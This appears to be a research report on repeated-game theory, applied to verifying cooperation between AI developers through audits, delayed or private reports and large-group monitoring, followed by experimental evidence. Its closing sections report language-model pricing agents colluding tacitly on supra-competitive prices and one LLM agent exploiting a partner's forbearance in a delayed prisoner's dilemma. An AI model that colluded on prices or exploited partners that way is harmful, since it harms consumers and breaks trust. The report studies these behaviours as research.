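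Suppose two developers run a joint safety project. Breakthroughs occur at random, on average twice a year if both contribute fully and once a year if one secretly holds back its staff. A breakthrough is good news because it is more likely when both cooperate, so only its absence can count against them. The developers review progress at fixed intervals and choose their staffing until the next review. If punishment depends on whether there has been a breakthrough since the last review, the length of the interval determines how strongly the lack of one suggests that someone held back.

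| Interval between reviews | No breakthrough if both contribute | No breakthrough if one holds back | ℓ | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14% | 37% | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 6 months | 37% | 61% | 1.65 | 0.46 |
| 3 months | 61% | 78% | 1.28 | no cooperation |
| 1 month | 85% | 92% | 1.09 | no cooperation |

A month without a breakthrough is normal even when everyone works hard, so punishing it would hurt honest partners nearly as often as dishonest ones. As the interval shrinks, ℓ approaches 1 and the loss g/(ℓ − 1) grows without limit. Two developers who respond every month therefore cannot cooperate, but they could if they responded once a year and had a yearly δ of at least 0.75.

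The result is different with bad news. Suppose that security incidents at a shared facility occur on average once a year if both developers follow the rules and three times a year if one cuts corners. In a short interval, an incident is unlikely in either case, but almost three times as likely if someone is cutting corners. As the interval shrinks, ℓ approaches 3 and the best payoff approaches 1.5. The agreement survives quick reactions because the developers punish only when an incident occurs, and shortening the interval does not weaken an incident as evidence of cutting corners.

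A breach must still cause enough extra incidents. In the limit of very short intervals, the number it adds per year, multiplied by v, must be at least rg. If incidents never occurred under compliance, v would equal π, and this condition would be the same as the one for random detection with accurate reports.

Many arrangements for checking on AI developers would produce both bad news, such as a whistleblower's complaint or the discovery of undeclared chips, and good news, such as a completed safety evaluation. The absence of a completed evaluation in any particular week means little. A party that treats each missing document as a possible breach will punish the innocent far more often than one that looks at a year's record.

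### How much any arrangement can achieve

Secrecy, pooling and payments between the players all make better use of the same evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that applies to every such arrangement. In any equilibrium, and for any way in which a player might deviate,

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

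The deviation gain is the average amount per period that the player would gain, before any punishment, by deviating in this way throughout. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff per period varies over the game. Both are averages over the whole game, with later periods counting for less. Variance matters because rewards and punishments are changes in payoff, and a player that always earned the same would have no reason to care about the reports.

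Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each possible signal, one takes the proportionate change in its probability, squares it, and averages the squares using the probabilities under compliance. Statisticians call this the χ²-divergence. In the example with failure probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, cheating raises the probability of a fail by 25% and lowers that of a pass, from 0.6 to 0.5, by about 17%. Detectability is therefore

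0.4 × (0.1/0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.1/0.6)² ≈ 0.042.

For the much better audit with probabilities of 5% and 50%, it is about 4.3, a hundred times as high.

The proof starts from the fact that a report can deter cheating only if future payoffs depend on it. A cheater's expected loss cannot exceed the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of those future payoffs. When evidence is weak, deterrence therefore requires large swings in future payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky then add up the swings required in every period and show that the total is limited by the variation in actual payoffs.

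To see what this rules out, suppose the two developers both cooperate for a share c of the time and both defect for the rest. A developer that always defected would gain 1 whenever it was supposed to cooperate, so its deviation gain is c. Detectability is 0.042c, because the deviation changes nothing in periods when it would have defected anyway. Payoffs alternate between 2 and 0, which gives a variance of 4c(1 − c). Inserting these values and simplifying gives

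1 − c ≥ 6(1 − δ)/δ.

If δ is below 6/7, or about 0.86, the developers cannot cooperate in this way, however they handle the audit results. At δ = 0.994 they must spend at least 3.6% of the time in mutual defection, which limits their payoff to about 1.93. The 50-period review yields almost 1.5, somewhat below this limit, and the four-period rule falls much further short. The square root makes strong temptations especially hard to deter. With g = 8 instead of 1, the developers need either 64 times as much evidence to cooperate at the same δ, or a δ above 0.997 with the existing audit.

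The limit holds whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately tells each player what to do, so secrecy rules cannot overcome it. Dividing the same stream of evidence into shorter periods doesn't help either, because the limit depends on how much evidence accumulates over the time that the players care about. In the standard models, a period half as long contains about half as much evidence, but 1 − δ is also about half as large, so their ratio stays the same.

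Satisfying the inequality does not guarantee cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky studied a prisoner's dilemma with frequent choices and separate public signals about each player. For an equilibrium to bring both players within 10% of full cooperation, detectability must be at least twice 1 − δ. Such an equilibrium certainly exists if detectability is about 340 times 1 − δ. Between these two values, the general results don't establish whether one exists.

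### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Pooling allowed some cooperation where there would otherwise have been none, because the joint audit could not identify the culprit. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that pooling helps much less when signals distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

With a finite number of actions and signals of this kind, the loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ) if players see each signal as soon as it arrives. Withholding the signals can reduce the loss further, but only by a factor that grows very slowly as players become more patient. Between δ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9999, the largest possible factor increases by only about 40%, while the loss falls by 90%. Pooling the signals makes the evidence more precise, but it also requires larger punishments. These are harder to carry out as transfers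 between players, so more of the value taken from the punished player goes to no one. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the two effects nearly cancel when players are patient.

Two developers who can afford separate audits should therefore usually prefer them to a secret joint review. In the example, transfers based on separate results gave each developer the full payoff of 2 and required a δ of only 0.83, whereas the joint review gave each less and required a δ of 0.994. Secrecy also keeps a developer from correcting an honest mistake, because it does not know its score. The case for pooling is strongest where the evidence cannot show who was responsible, as in the settings that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce studied.

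### A lag is not the same as pooling

Delay alone does not provide the benefits of pooling. Suppose each result of the joint audit arrives three periods late, and the developers judge it by itself when it arrives. The method of separate threads then gives ordinary repeated games, each with a discount factor of δ⁴. The formula π − g/(ℓ − 1) does not contain the discount factor, so it still gives −2 and cooperation remains impossible. Pooling with T = 4 also makes the oldest result wait three extra periods, but very patient developers can then earn about 1.

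Releasing results in batches helps only if the developers make a single decision about punishment based on all the results together. If the auditor published four results at once but the developers decided on a separate punishment for each fail, every period would still need its own threat, and the loss from false alarms would still be 4 per period.

However, a lag can make it possible to pool reports, because players can't see early results while they are still choosing what to do. This may explain why Obara and Bhaskar found that a one-period lag halves the loss of a very patient firm. The firm acts twice before any news arrives, so the prospect of one punishment can discipline it in both periods. The lag would not help if customers judged each period separately.

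An auditor can also collect evidence promptly but judge it later, so that records don't disappear before anyone examines them. Weak findings should be held longer than strong ones. For weak indications, such as unusual electricity use, reviewing the whole record yearly will punish fewer innocent developers than reacting to each one. A finding that could hardly occur under compliance, such as a hidden data centre full of running chips, has a very high ℓ and causes almost no false alarms. Waiting until the review to act on it would only give the cheater more time.

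## Private reports and large groups

So far, this report has mostly assumed that both developers can read the same audit results. If each relies on its own informants instead, a developer that hears of a breach does not know what the other has heard, and the other may mistake any punishment for a new breach.

### Why private evidence undoes punishment

Wolitzky shows how serious the problem is with a two-period example. In the first period, the players face the prisoner's dilemma with π = 2 and g = 1. In the second, which stands for the rest of the relationship, each player chooses to continue on good terms or on bad terms. Each earns 3 if both choose good terms, 1 if both choose bad terms, and 0 if their choices differ. If everyone saw what happened in the first period, the players could agree to choose good terms after mutual cooperation and bad terms otherwise. A player who cheated would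 then gain 1 in the first period and lose 2 in the second.

Suppose instead that each developer has a private informant who wrongly reports cheating 1% of the time, independently of the other informant. Developer A complies and hears that B cheated. If A believes that B follows the agreement, it must conclude that its informant made a mistake. B's informant has most likely reported that A complied, in which case B will choose good terms. A expects 2.97 from good terms and 0.01 from bad terms, so it ignores the report. B can predict this, so it has no reason to comply in the first period.

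Wolitzky proves that when errors in the players' private reports are independent, however rare they are, both players defect in the first period of any equilibrium in which each strictly prefers its own choices to any alternative. The agreement to cooperate survives if errors are rare and the players' two informants nearly always make the same ones, because a player who receives a bad report can then infer that the other has received one too.

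Players can escape this result by responding to bad reports only some of the time. In one construction, each developer chooses its probability of responding so that the other is indifferent between complying and cheating. With δ = 0.9 and nearly perfect reports, a developer would withdraw after about 5.6% of bad reports and, once it had withdrawn, return after about 5.6% of good ones. Each developer is indifferent whatever reports the other has received, so it does not need to guess what they were. Theorists call such equilibria belief-free and have used them to prove folk theorems for very general kinds of private monitoring. Wolitzky considers their realism debatable. A truly indifferent developer would probably act on some small consideration of its own, such as a temporary staff shortage, rather than on a report it believes to be mistaken.

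Private reports that nearly always agree can also cause trouble if punishments are permanent. Suppose two developers study the same satellite images. One reads an image as evidence of a breach and withdraws cooperation for good, but every later image suggests that the other is still complying. The first developer may come to believe that the other never noticed a problem, and it would then do better to resume cooperation than to provoke a real breakdown. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) showed that when private signals are varied enough, most strategies in which an old report can influence behaviour indefinitely fail for this reason.

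Developers will rarely disagree about the record if their strategies depend only on the last few reports. Two developers that agree on 99% of images will agree on all of the last five about 95% of the time. However, every breach eventually drops out of the record. Mailath and Morris note that, for some payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, using only recent reports greatly reduces what players who follow the same strategy can achieve.

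In some games private reports can also help, because a player who knows less about what the others are about to do finds it harder to pick a good moment to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding Payoffs in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, found that private reports do not lower the basic threshold in a prisoner's dilemma where the temptation gain g is no larger than the loss s. In that game, no system of reports, public or private, can support any cooperation if δ is below g/(π + g).

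### Why anyone would report honestly

The obvious remedy is for players to tell one another what they have seen. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied firms that can secretly cut their prices and see only their own sales. The firms can announce what they have observed and base punishments on these announcements, which everyone hears. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which firms make these announcements voluntarily, and proved folk theorems for them.

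Each player needs a reason to tell the truth. Suppose an accusation ends the agreement between two developers. A developer with evidence of cheating has already suffered from the breach and would also lose all future cooperation by reporting it, so it stays silent. If the accused instead pays the accuser 10, like the developer that failed its audit in the earlier example, each developer gains by making false accusations. Developers can be relied on to report honestly only if their reports about others don't change their own payoffs.

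Three developers can arrange honest reporting more easily than two. If A reports that B cheated, B can pay C. A then has no reason to accuse B falsely or to hide B's cheating, and the group loses nothing. With only two, B's payment must either go to A, which tempts A to lie, or be wasted.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, similarly obtained a stronger result for three or more players than for two. With at least three players, the group may be able to detect a deviation without hearing from everyone, and Compte proved a folk theorem in which the threat is a return to the one-shot equilibrium. Compte could not obtain a similar theorem for two players, but showed that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. Players in these games also benefit from waiting to share their observations, for the same reason that the two developers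 benefited from pooling audit results. Obara extended Compte's technique to correlated private signals, which let a player guess from its own evidence what the others have seen.

Even honest communication is not enough to sustain cooperation if nobody can tell who cheated. In Laclau (2012), *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, each player interacts only with its neighbours in a network and sees its own payoff but not their actions. All players can communicate freely. Laclau proved a folk theorem for networks in which each player's neighbours differ from those of every other player, and showed that it fails in all other networks. For example, if two suppliers serve exactly the same customers, the customers may notice that one has cheated, but they cannot work out which, even if they share everything they have observed.

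### Reports that may never arrive

Splitting a game into threads handles late reports only if their delay has a known limit. Many sources have no such limit. A whistleblower, for example, may wait for years or never come forward. In the general model of Fudenberg and colleagues, each report arrives after a random delay, some reports never arrive, and only the recipient knows when a report has arrived. A developer that has received no report about January therefore cannot tell whether the other developer has received one. Fudenberg and colleagues proved two folk theorems for this situation.

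The first covers two players who cannot communicate. It assumes that a report, if it arrives, almost always identifies the other player's action correctly, and that each player has only a small chance of never receiving it. Players who are patient enough can then sustain essentially any outcome that gives each of them more than the other player could limit them to.

The players again use threads, with the rounds of each thread spaced so widely that few reports miss the next round. Suppose 1% of reports never arrive, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of arriving in each period until it does. After ten periods, only about 1.1% are missing. Wider spacing cannot reduce this below 1%, so the theorem needs the chance of permanent loss to be small. Within each thread, the players ignore late reports. They divide the thread into blocks and use strategies that are belief-free at the start of each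 block, so a report that arrives after its block ends gives nobody a reason to act differently.

As with bounded lags, every report must carry a timestamp. Without one, a developer that learns the other exceeded the ceiling cannot tell whether this was a new breach or part of a punishment both had already accepted.

The second theorem allows any number of players and noisy signals, but requires communication. Everyone who receives a report about a given period receives the same one, though at different times. After waiting long enough, each player announces either what the report contained or that it has received nothing, and the others hear this immediately. Later play depends only on the announcements. If two players announce different results, or if nobody has received anything, all players return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium in that thread.

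Lying is then dangerous, because a player that received a fail and announces a pass will almost certainly contradict someone else and end cooperation. A player that received nothing and invents a result expects the same risk only if it thinks that others have probably received the report. If two developers each lose 1% of their reports independently, one that has received nothing is 99% sure that the other has received the report. If there is also a 1% chance that the auditor fails to send the report to anyone, a developer that has received nothing is only 49% sure of this. Admitting that it received nothing will probably make the agreement collapse, so it may prefer to invent a result.

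The theorem therefore requires that when one player has no report, the chance that no player has one is small. Each player's chance of never receiving a report must also be small, and the signals must distinguish deviations by different players, much as in the folk theorem for noisy public signals. At least two signals must be possible whatever the players do. Under these conditions, patient players can sustain essentially any outcome that they all prefer to the one-shot equilibrium.

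Fudenberg and colleagues do not know whether the first theorem extends to three or more players, because the method they adapted relies on communication phases when there are more than two. The second theorem still holds if messages are also late, provided their delay has a known limit, but nobody has shown what happens without such a limit. Both theorems fix the distribution of lags and then consider ever more patient players. The theorems probably still hold if longer lags become somewhat more likely as patience increases, but Fudenberg and colleagues do not know how fast that likelihood could rise before the theorems fail.

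### How much information a large group needs

A group of any size could in principle cooperate using a single alarm that sounds whenever anyone breaks the rules, because each member would know that its own breach would set off the alarm. This certainty is lost if members sometimes break the rules by mistake, since a deliberate breach changes the outcome only if nobody else has already set off the alarm. If each member has a 1% chance of breaking the rules by mistake in any period, the chance that nobody else has set off the alarm is 91% in a group of ten, 37% in a group of a hundred and 0.004% in a group of a thousand.

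Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, use channel capacity, a concept from information theory, to measure how much a group needs to know. The channel capacity C of a monitoring system is the most that one period's reports can reduce uncertainty about what all the members did. A single pass-or-fail result for the whole group carries at most one bit, however many members it has, while a separate pass-or-fail result for each member can carry up to one bit per member. The per-capita channel capacity is C divided by the number of members, N.

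Cooperation is impossible when C/N is far below 1 − δ, which is the discount rate per period. More exactly, in any equilibrium,

average deviation gain ≤ constant × √[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N],

where the constant depends on the range of payoffs and on how often members' conduct goes wrong by accident. When the right-hand side is close to zero, members on average have almost nothing to gain by deviating. In a prisoner's dilemma, that can only mean that nearly everyone is already defecting.

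The result combines the general limit on incentives, which depends on how detectable each member's deviation is, with the fact that the available information is divided among the members. If their accidents are independent, the total information that the reports provide about each member separately cannot exceed C. For a group that relies on one pass-or-fail result, or for firms that watch only a market price, 1/(1 − δ) must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of members. In rating systems like those of eBay and Airbnb, C grows with the number of members, so size alone does not prevent cooperation.

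Like the general limit, this one holds for both public and private reports. If accidents affect separate groups of K members at once, C in the formula becomes KC. When K equals N, the limit no longer depends on the size of the whole group.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that this necessary condition is close to sufficient. If an auditor publishes each member's record independently with probability C/N, members can cooperate when (1 − δ) × N log N/C is close to zero. This is stricter than the necessary condition by a factor of log N, or about 7 for a thousand members. The extra factor arises because members are penalised through lower future payoffs, and there is a limit to how much each can lose. In a larger group, someone is more likely to reach that limit through bad luck, and everyone's behaviour then has to change for a while. The proof requires a separate signal about each member, and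 Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the result holds without one.

### Individual and collective penalties

How much cooperation a group can sustain with a given amount of information depends on whom it punishes. Suppose each member's record looks like a breach 10% of the time if the member complied and 60% of the time if the member cheated, with π = 2 and g = 1. Each period, an auditor opens each record with probability 10%. Any member whose opened record looks like a breach pays a fine, which the other members share.

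Cheating raises a member's chance of paying by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, so a fine of 20 is enough to deter it. As with the payments between two developers, an honest member receives as much on average from others' errors as it pays for its own. It will pay a fine rather than lose the agreement if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 0.91. None of these figures depends on the size of the group. The auditor must open more records in a larger group, but the system never needs more than 0.1 bits per member.

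Suppose the auditor opens every record, but the only penalty is to end the agreement for everyone when the number of bad records exceeds a limit. A cheater then affects the outcome only if its record pushes the total over that limit. In a group of a thousand, honest members produce about 100 bad records per period, give or take 9 or 10. If the limit were just above 100, bad luck would end the agreement far more often than one cheater's record would. Deterring cheating without losing more to false alarms than cooperation is worth requires a limit of about 190. An honest group would almost never reach that number, but one cheater would almost never push the total over it either, so the penalty would have to be enormous. The table shows the lowest δ at which each system can work.

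| Members | Individual fines, a tenth of records opened | Collective penalty, all records opened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 1 − δ below about 10⁻¹⁹ |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern is general. When all members' future payoffs rise and fall together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with group size. Better records do not help, because the best collective scheme uses them only to choose between two outcomes for everyone. The railway cartel's price wars were collective penalties of this kind, and they could work because the cartel had few firms.

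Large groups that cooperate usually punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each producer's sales, and can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup, fine them and ultimately seize their farms. The members do not appear to fear a general price war.

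### A few bad apples

Even perfect information may not sustain cooperation if some members will never cooperate. In a classic strategy for sustaining cooperation among strangers, called contagion, everyone cooperates until they meet a defector and then defects against everybody. Wolitzky explains that this can deter cheating in quite large populations because defection spreads so fast that the patience required grows only with the logarithm of the population size. But a single member that always defects sets off the contagion and ruins cooperation for everyone.

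Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that for a broad class of large groups, no other strategy does better. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The game is anonymous, which means that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.
- Some players may be "bad apples" that always take the same action, and anyone who takes this action earns more than anyone who takes a different one in the same round. Defection has this property when players meet at random and do not know whom they are facing.
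- The number of bad apples is uncertain in a smooth way, so that any given number is about as likely as one more. This is true of a large population if each member has the same independent chance of being a bad apple.

The advantage of the bad apples' action must also not shrink to zero as the group grows, and one player's choice must have a limited effect on the group's total payoff. Under these conditions, the ordinary players in a large enough group defect almost all the time too, no matter how patient they are or how well they can observe one another.

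Suppose an ordinary player copies the bad apples. The group then behaves exactly as if it had one more bad apple, say 101 instead of 100, and those two numbers were about equally likely anyway. The others cannot respond much to such a small change, so their response does the player almost no harm. Bad apples also earn more than cooperators in every round. Ordinary players would therefore gain by switching unless they were already defecting nearly all the time.

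With π = 2, g = s = 1, and one player in a hundred a bad apple on average, the theorem implies that ordinary players can cooperate at most about 20% of the time in a population of 10,000, and at most about 2% in a population of a million. If a large population contains only one bad apple on average, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The limit is also uninformative if everyone knows in advance exactly how many bad apples there are.

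The result requires anonymity. If players know whom they are facing before they act, each pair can treat its meetings as a separate repeated game, and bad apples harm only their own relationships. This is one reason to give software agents lasting identities. However, two members of a large population rarely meet. In a group of a thousand that forms random pairs every period, a given pair meets about once in a thousand periods, so members need a δ of about 0.998 to cooperate in this way.

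### When punishing individuals is cheap

Identifying players helps only if the group can then make defectors worse off than everyone else. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) extended the theorem to games in which players can reward and punish particular individuals. An action is population dominant if anyone who takes it always earns more than the average member, by a margin that grows with the share of members who act differently. When bad apples take such an action, cooperation again disappears in large populations. The group cannot make a defector worse off than average without harming everyone else at least as much, so ordinary players do better to behave like the bad apples.

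In one of their examples, players meet in pairs, know each other's identity and choose whether to help. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by C, raises the partner's by B and raises that of every other member of the population by X. If X is zero, the others can refuse to help a known defector while continuing to help one another, which leaves the defector worse off than they are. But if X is large, the defector benefits from all the help that the others exchange. Defection becomes population dominant when X exceeds (B − C)/2, which equals 1 when C is 1 and B is 3. Above this threshold, almost everyone defects in a large group, whatever the monitoring, while below it ordinary players can cooperate with one another if they are patient enough and see all actions.

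Ordinary players cooperate in the first round to show that they are not bad apples. After that, they help only the players who also cooperated in that round. An ordinary player that imitates a bad apple loses this help, so it has a reason to show that it is ordinary.

Voluntary rewards are less effective than compulsory fines. In another example, members can contribute to a public good and can also send money to those who contribute, at a small transaction cost. Someone who does neither still earns more than the average, because everyone benefits from the public good but only those who send rewards pay for them. Cooperation therefore fails even though the rewards go to contributors. The group can cooperate if it can fine members who do not contribute. Rewards can also sustain contributions in a large group if they come from a separate funder that has enough money and that everyone knows will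 pay.

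## Experiments with people, learning algorithms and language models

In theory, delay harms cooperation when reports are accurate, but it can help when reports are noisy and players judge many of them together. Laboratory experiments with people support the first prediction, but the main test of the second found the opposite effect. Experiments with software are newer and harder to interpret. Some use learning algorithms that firms may not use in practice, and others use language models whose choices depend heavily on how the researcher words the game.

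### Accurate observation and fast reactions

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for one minute at a time, with a new partner each time. In the main version, players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment and saw each other's switches almost at once. In a second version, the minute was divided into eight rounds, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each round. In a third, they made a single choice.

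The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after they had gained some experience. Its payoffs are relative to mutual defection.

| π | g | s | Free switching | Eight rounds | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Everyone knew when the minute would end, so by the usual reasoning about a known last round they should have defected throughout. Friedman and Oprea argue that this reasoning loses its force when reactions are fast. Compared with the best reply to whatever the other player had planned, a player who follows a trigger strategy loses at most

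(g + s)τ,

where τ is the reaction time as a share of the whole game. Players took a median of 0.62 seconds to answer a defection, so τ was about 0.01. With the payoffs in the second row, such a player could lose at most 0.12, which is small compared with the 6 that mutual cooperation is worth. With eight rounds, τ is 1/8 and the possible loss rises to 1.5. Players who ignore very small losses will go on cooperating in the first case but may not in the second.

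From this idea and some simplifying assumptions about when players plan to defect, Friedman and Oprea predicted the median share of time in mutual cooperation. In terms of π, g and s, their prediction is

1 − √2 × τ × (π + g + s)/π.

For the payoffs in the second row, the predicted cooperation rate falls by about 7 percentage points for each second of reaction time and reaches zero at about 14 seconds. New sessions with these payoffs divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the rounds grew longer, close to the prediction. It was nearly as common with one-second rounds as when players could switch freely, but it never became established with rounds of 15 seconds or more. Longer rounds delayed both the news of a defection and the chance to respond, so these results concern the total time a cheater has before a response takes effect.

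Few pairs punished for long. When a player broke off mutual cooperation with more than ten seconds left, that player went back to cooperating in 82% of cases, and the other player offered a truce in another 16%. The pair eventually resumed mutual cooperation in 85% of cases. Forgiving carried little risk because players could react quickly. A player who offered a truce and met another defection could withdraw the offer within a second.

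### Noisy signals, shown live or in blocks

In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) kept the fast pace but hid the other player's choices. Their participants, 248 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, saw only an on-screen line that moved up or down every 0.15 seconds. It moved up with probability 3/4 if both players cooperated and 1/2 otherwise. Each 0.15-second period had a 1 in 700 chance of ending the match, so matches lasted 105 seconds on average. Some participants watched the line live, while others saw its movements only every 15 seconds, in blocks of 100 periods.

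Mutual cooperation paid each player 15 points per period, and mutual defection paid 2. A lone defector earned 20 and the cooperator earned nothing, so π is 13 and g is 5. A downward move is twice as likely after a defection, so ℓ is 2. The formula for prompt results, π − g/(ℓ − 1), gives each player 10 points, 8 more than mutual defection. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that no equilibrium based only on the live public signals can give a pair more than 20 points, compared with 30 under full cooperation. If players receive the signals in blocks of 100, a pair can in theory earn more than 29.

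In the experiment, delay lowered the cooperation rate by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 56%, and lowered average earnings by about 1.3 points per player per period. Delay also reduced earnings in a pilot with 66 participants and somewhat different rules. Slowing the game to one period per second made no significant difference.

In some sessions, participants could announce how often they would cooperate in the next block and how they would respond to the line's final position. These announcements raised the cooperation rate by about 11 points. Pairs who could make announcements and also watched the line live earned more than the theoretical maximum of 20. On average, participants promised to cooperate 63% of the time and cooperated 69% of the time. Those who promised more cooperation also cooperated more.

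Much of the harm from delay arose before anyone had seen a signal. Once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for each pair's choices in the first period of a match, delay no longer had a significant effect on mutual cooperation. The effect of communication shrank but remained significant. They suggest that delay makes it harder for people to learn what kind of partner they have, and that people who are unsure are less willing to start by cooperating. Such people resemble the cautious player in the risk-dominance test.

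Punishing only after an unbroken run of bad signals would also have required extreme patience. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that even for blocks of 20 periods, or three seconds, the average match would have to last more than 1,000 years. A less extreme rule would have worked in their experiment. If the players had ended cooperation with a probability of about 72% whenever at least 37 of the 100 signals in a block were bad, neither would have gained by defecting, and together they would have earned about 29.4 points per period.

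Participants would have had to work out such a rule themselves and trust their partner to follow it. Those who could send messages could announce such a threshold, but with delayed signals they still earned only about 20 points per pair. Parties to an agreement with a written review rule might do better than strangers with a few minutes to improvise one, but Evdokimov and Rahman did not test this. They also note that the railway cartel of the 1880s chose to publish its noisy statistics every week so that members could check on one another.

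Delay can also make punishment more harmful. *Why do you keep punishing me?* describes an online experiment in which participants managed a shared resource in a simulation with time delays and uncertainty. When delays were longer, letting participants punish one another could lower their payoffs. Communication reduced this harm but did not stop participants from overusing the resource.

### Stronger evidence and harsher punishment

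Better evidence might help people cooperate even if delay does not. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. After each round, both players saw one signal about each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time.

In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, players who made the same choice always received matching signals, even when both signals were wrong. Different signals therefore meant that exactly one player had defected. They appeared after 68% of lone defections and never after mutual cooperation. Players could therefore avoid false alarms, and the theoretical threshold for δ fell from 0.81, slightly above the value used in the experiment, to 0.54.

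Nevertheless, experienced participants cooperated 78% of the time with the better evidence and 79% with the weaker evidence. Bao and colleagues classified about three quarters of those with the weaker evidence as always cooperating, whatever the signals. With the better evidence, 40% followed a version of Grim that ended cooperation for good after any mismatch. When cooperators saw a bad signal about their partner and a good one about themselves, they cooperated in the next round 79% of the time with the weaker evidence but 33% with the better.

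Because some participants defected, the better evidence led to many lasting punishments. Cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds under the better evidence, compared with 9 points under the weaker evidence. All participants could chat for two minutes before each game, which may have made them more lenient when the evidence left room for doubt. An agreement that gains better means of detection may therefore also need a way for proven violators to return to compliance.

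### Pricing algorithms that learned to punish

Economists have also studied whether software can learn such punishments on its own. Much of this work uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run reward from each action in each situation. The program tries actions at random, updates the table with the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have produced the highest rewards.

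In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two such programs into a version of Green and Porter's market, with 15 possible output levels and two levels of demand. The programs could not communicate, remembered only the last price and had a δ of 0.95. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (ordinary competition) to 100% (a perfect cartel).

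| Demand | Programs see each other's output | Programs see only the price |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 84% | 90% |
| Random | 80% | 76% |

Hiding the rival's output behind random demand therefore lowered the programs' profits by less than four percentage points. The programs sustained high profits through price wars much like those in Green and Porter's model, which followed both real deviations and falls in demand. Because each program remembered only one period, it could not count how long a price war had lasted. Instead, it produced more the further the price had fallen. As the price recovered, the punishment became milder until the market returned to its collusive level.

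The price in these simulations was noisy but arrived immediately, so the simulations do not test delay. The programs also needed a great deal of practice. Calvano and colleagues ended a session only when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, or about 274 years at one price a day. Firms could shorten this only by training the programs in a simulation first, but the simulated rival might behave differently from the real one.

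Later work has narrowed the conditions under which such collusion arises. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning programs lowered their prices when demand was high, which reduced the incentive to undercut each other when it was most profitable. They sustained this pattern when both saw the change in demand but not when only one did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, and warnings that high prices alone do not establish collusion. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is little evidence that Q-learning is important in real pricing.

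Language models can set high prices without this long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on earlier experiments by Fish and others, in which language-model agents reached prices above the competitive level even though they could communicate only through the prices they set. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents told to be patient settled on prices about 22% above the competitive benchmark, while two short-sighted agents priced competitively.

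Collusion among patient agents weakened in markets with more agents. Prices were 36% above the benchmark with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also weakened when the agents differed in patience, and broke down when a language model faced a Q-learning program, which could not interpret the model's attempts to coordinate. Experiments that pair copies of one model may therefore overstate how well agents from different developers would cooperate.

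### Language models with delayed actions

Nishimoto and colleagues tested delay directly in February 2026. Two agents running on the same language model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice every second. Each earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone defector earned 5. A new choice took effect only when it reached a central server, after a fixed delay of between 0 and 20 seconds. The server then sent it to the other agent immediately.

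Nishimoto and colleagues stated the delay in the prompt and told each agent to maximise its own reward, without suggesting that it could use the delay to exploit the other. They gave both agents the same personality, with the highest possible agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest possible conscientiousness. They ran ten trials for each delay and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds of each trial.

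For both models, mutual cooperation was most common without delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in mutual defection hardly changed. Most of the lost cooperation was replaced by periods in which one agent exploited the other, which were most common at moderate delays. In one trial with a delay of 5 seconds, an agent took the lack of retaliation as evidence that its partner was patient and willing to go on cooperating, and then chose to defect.

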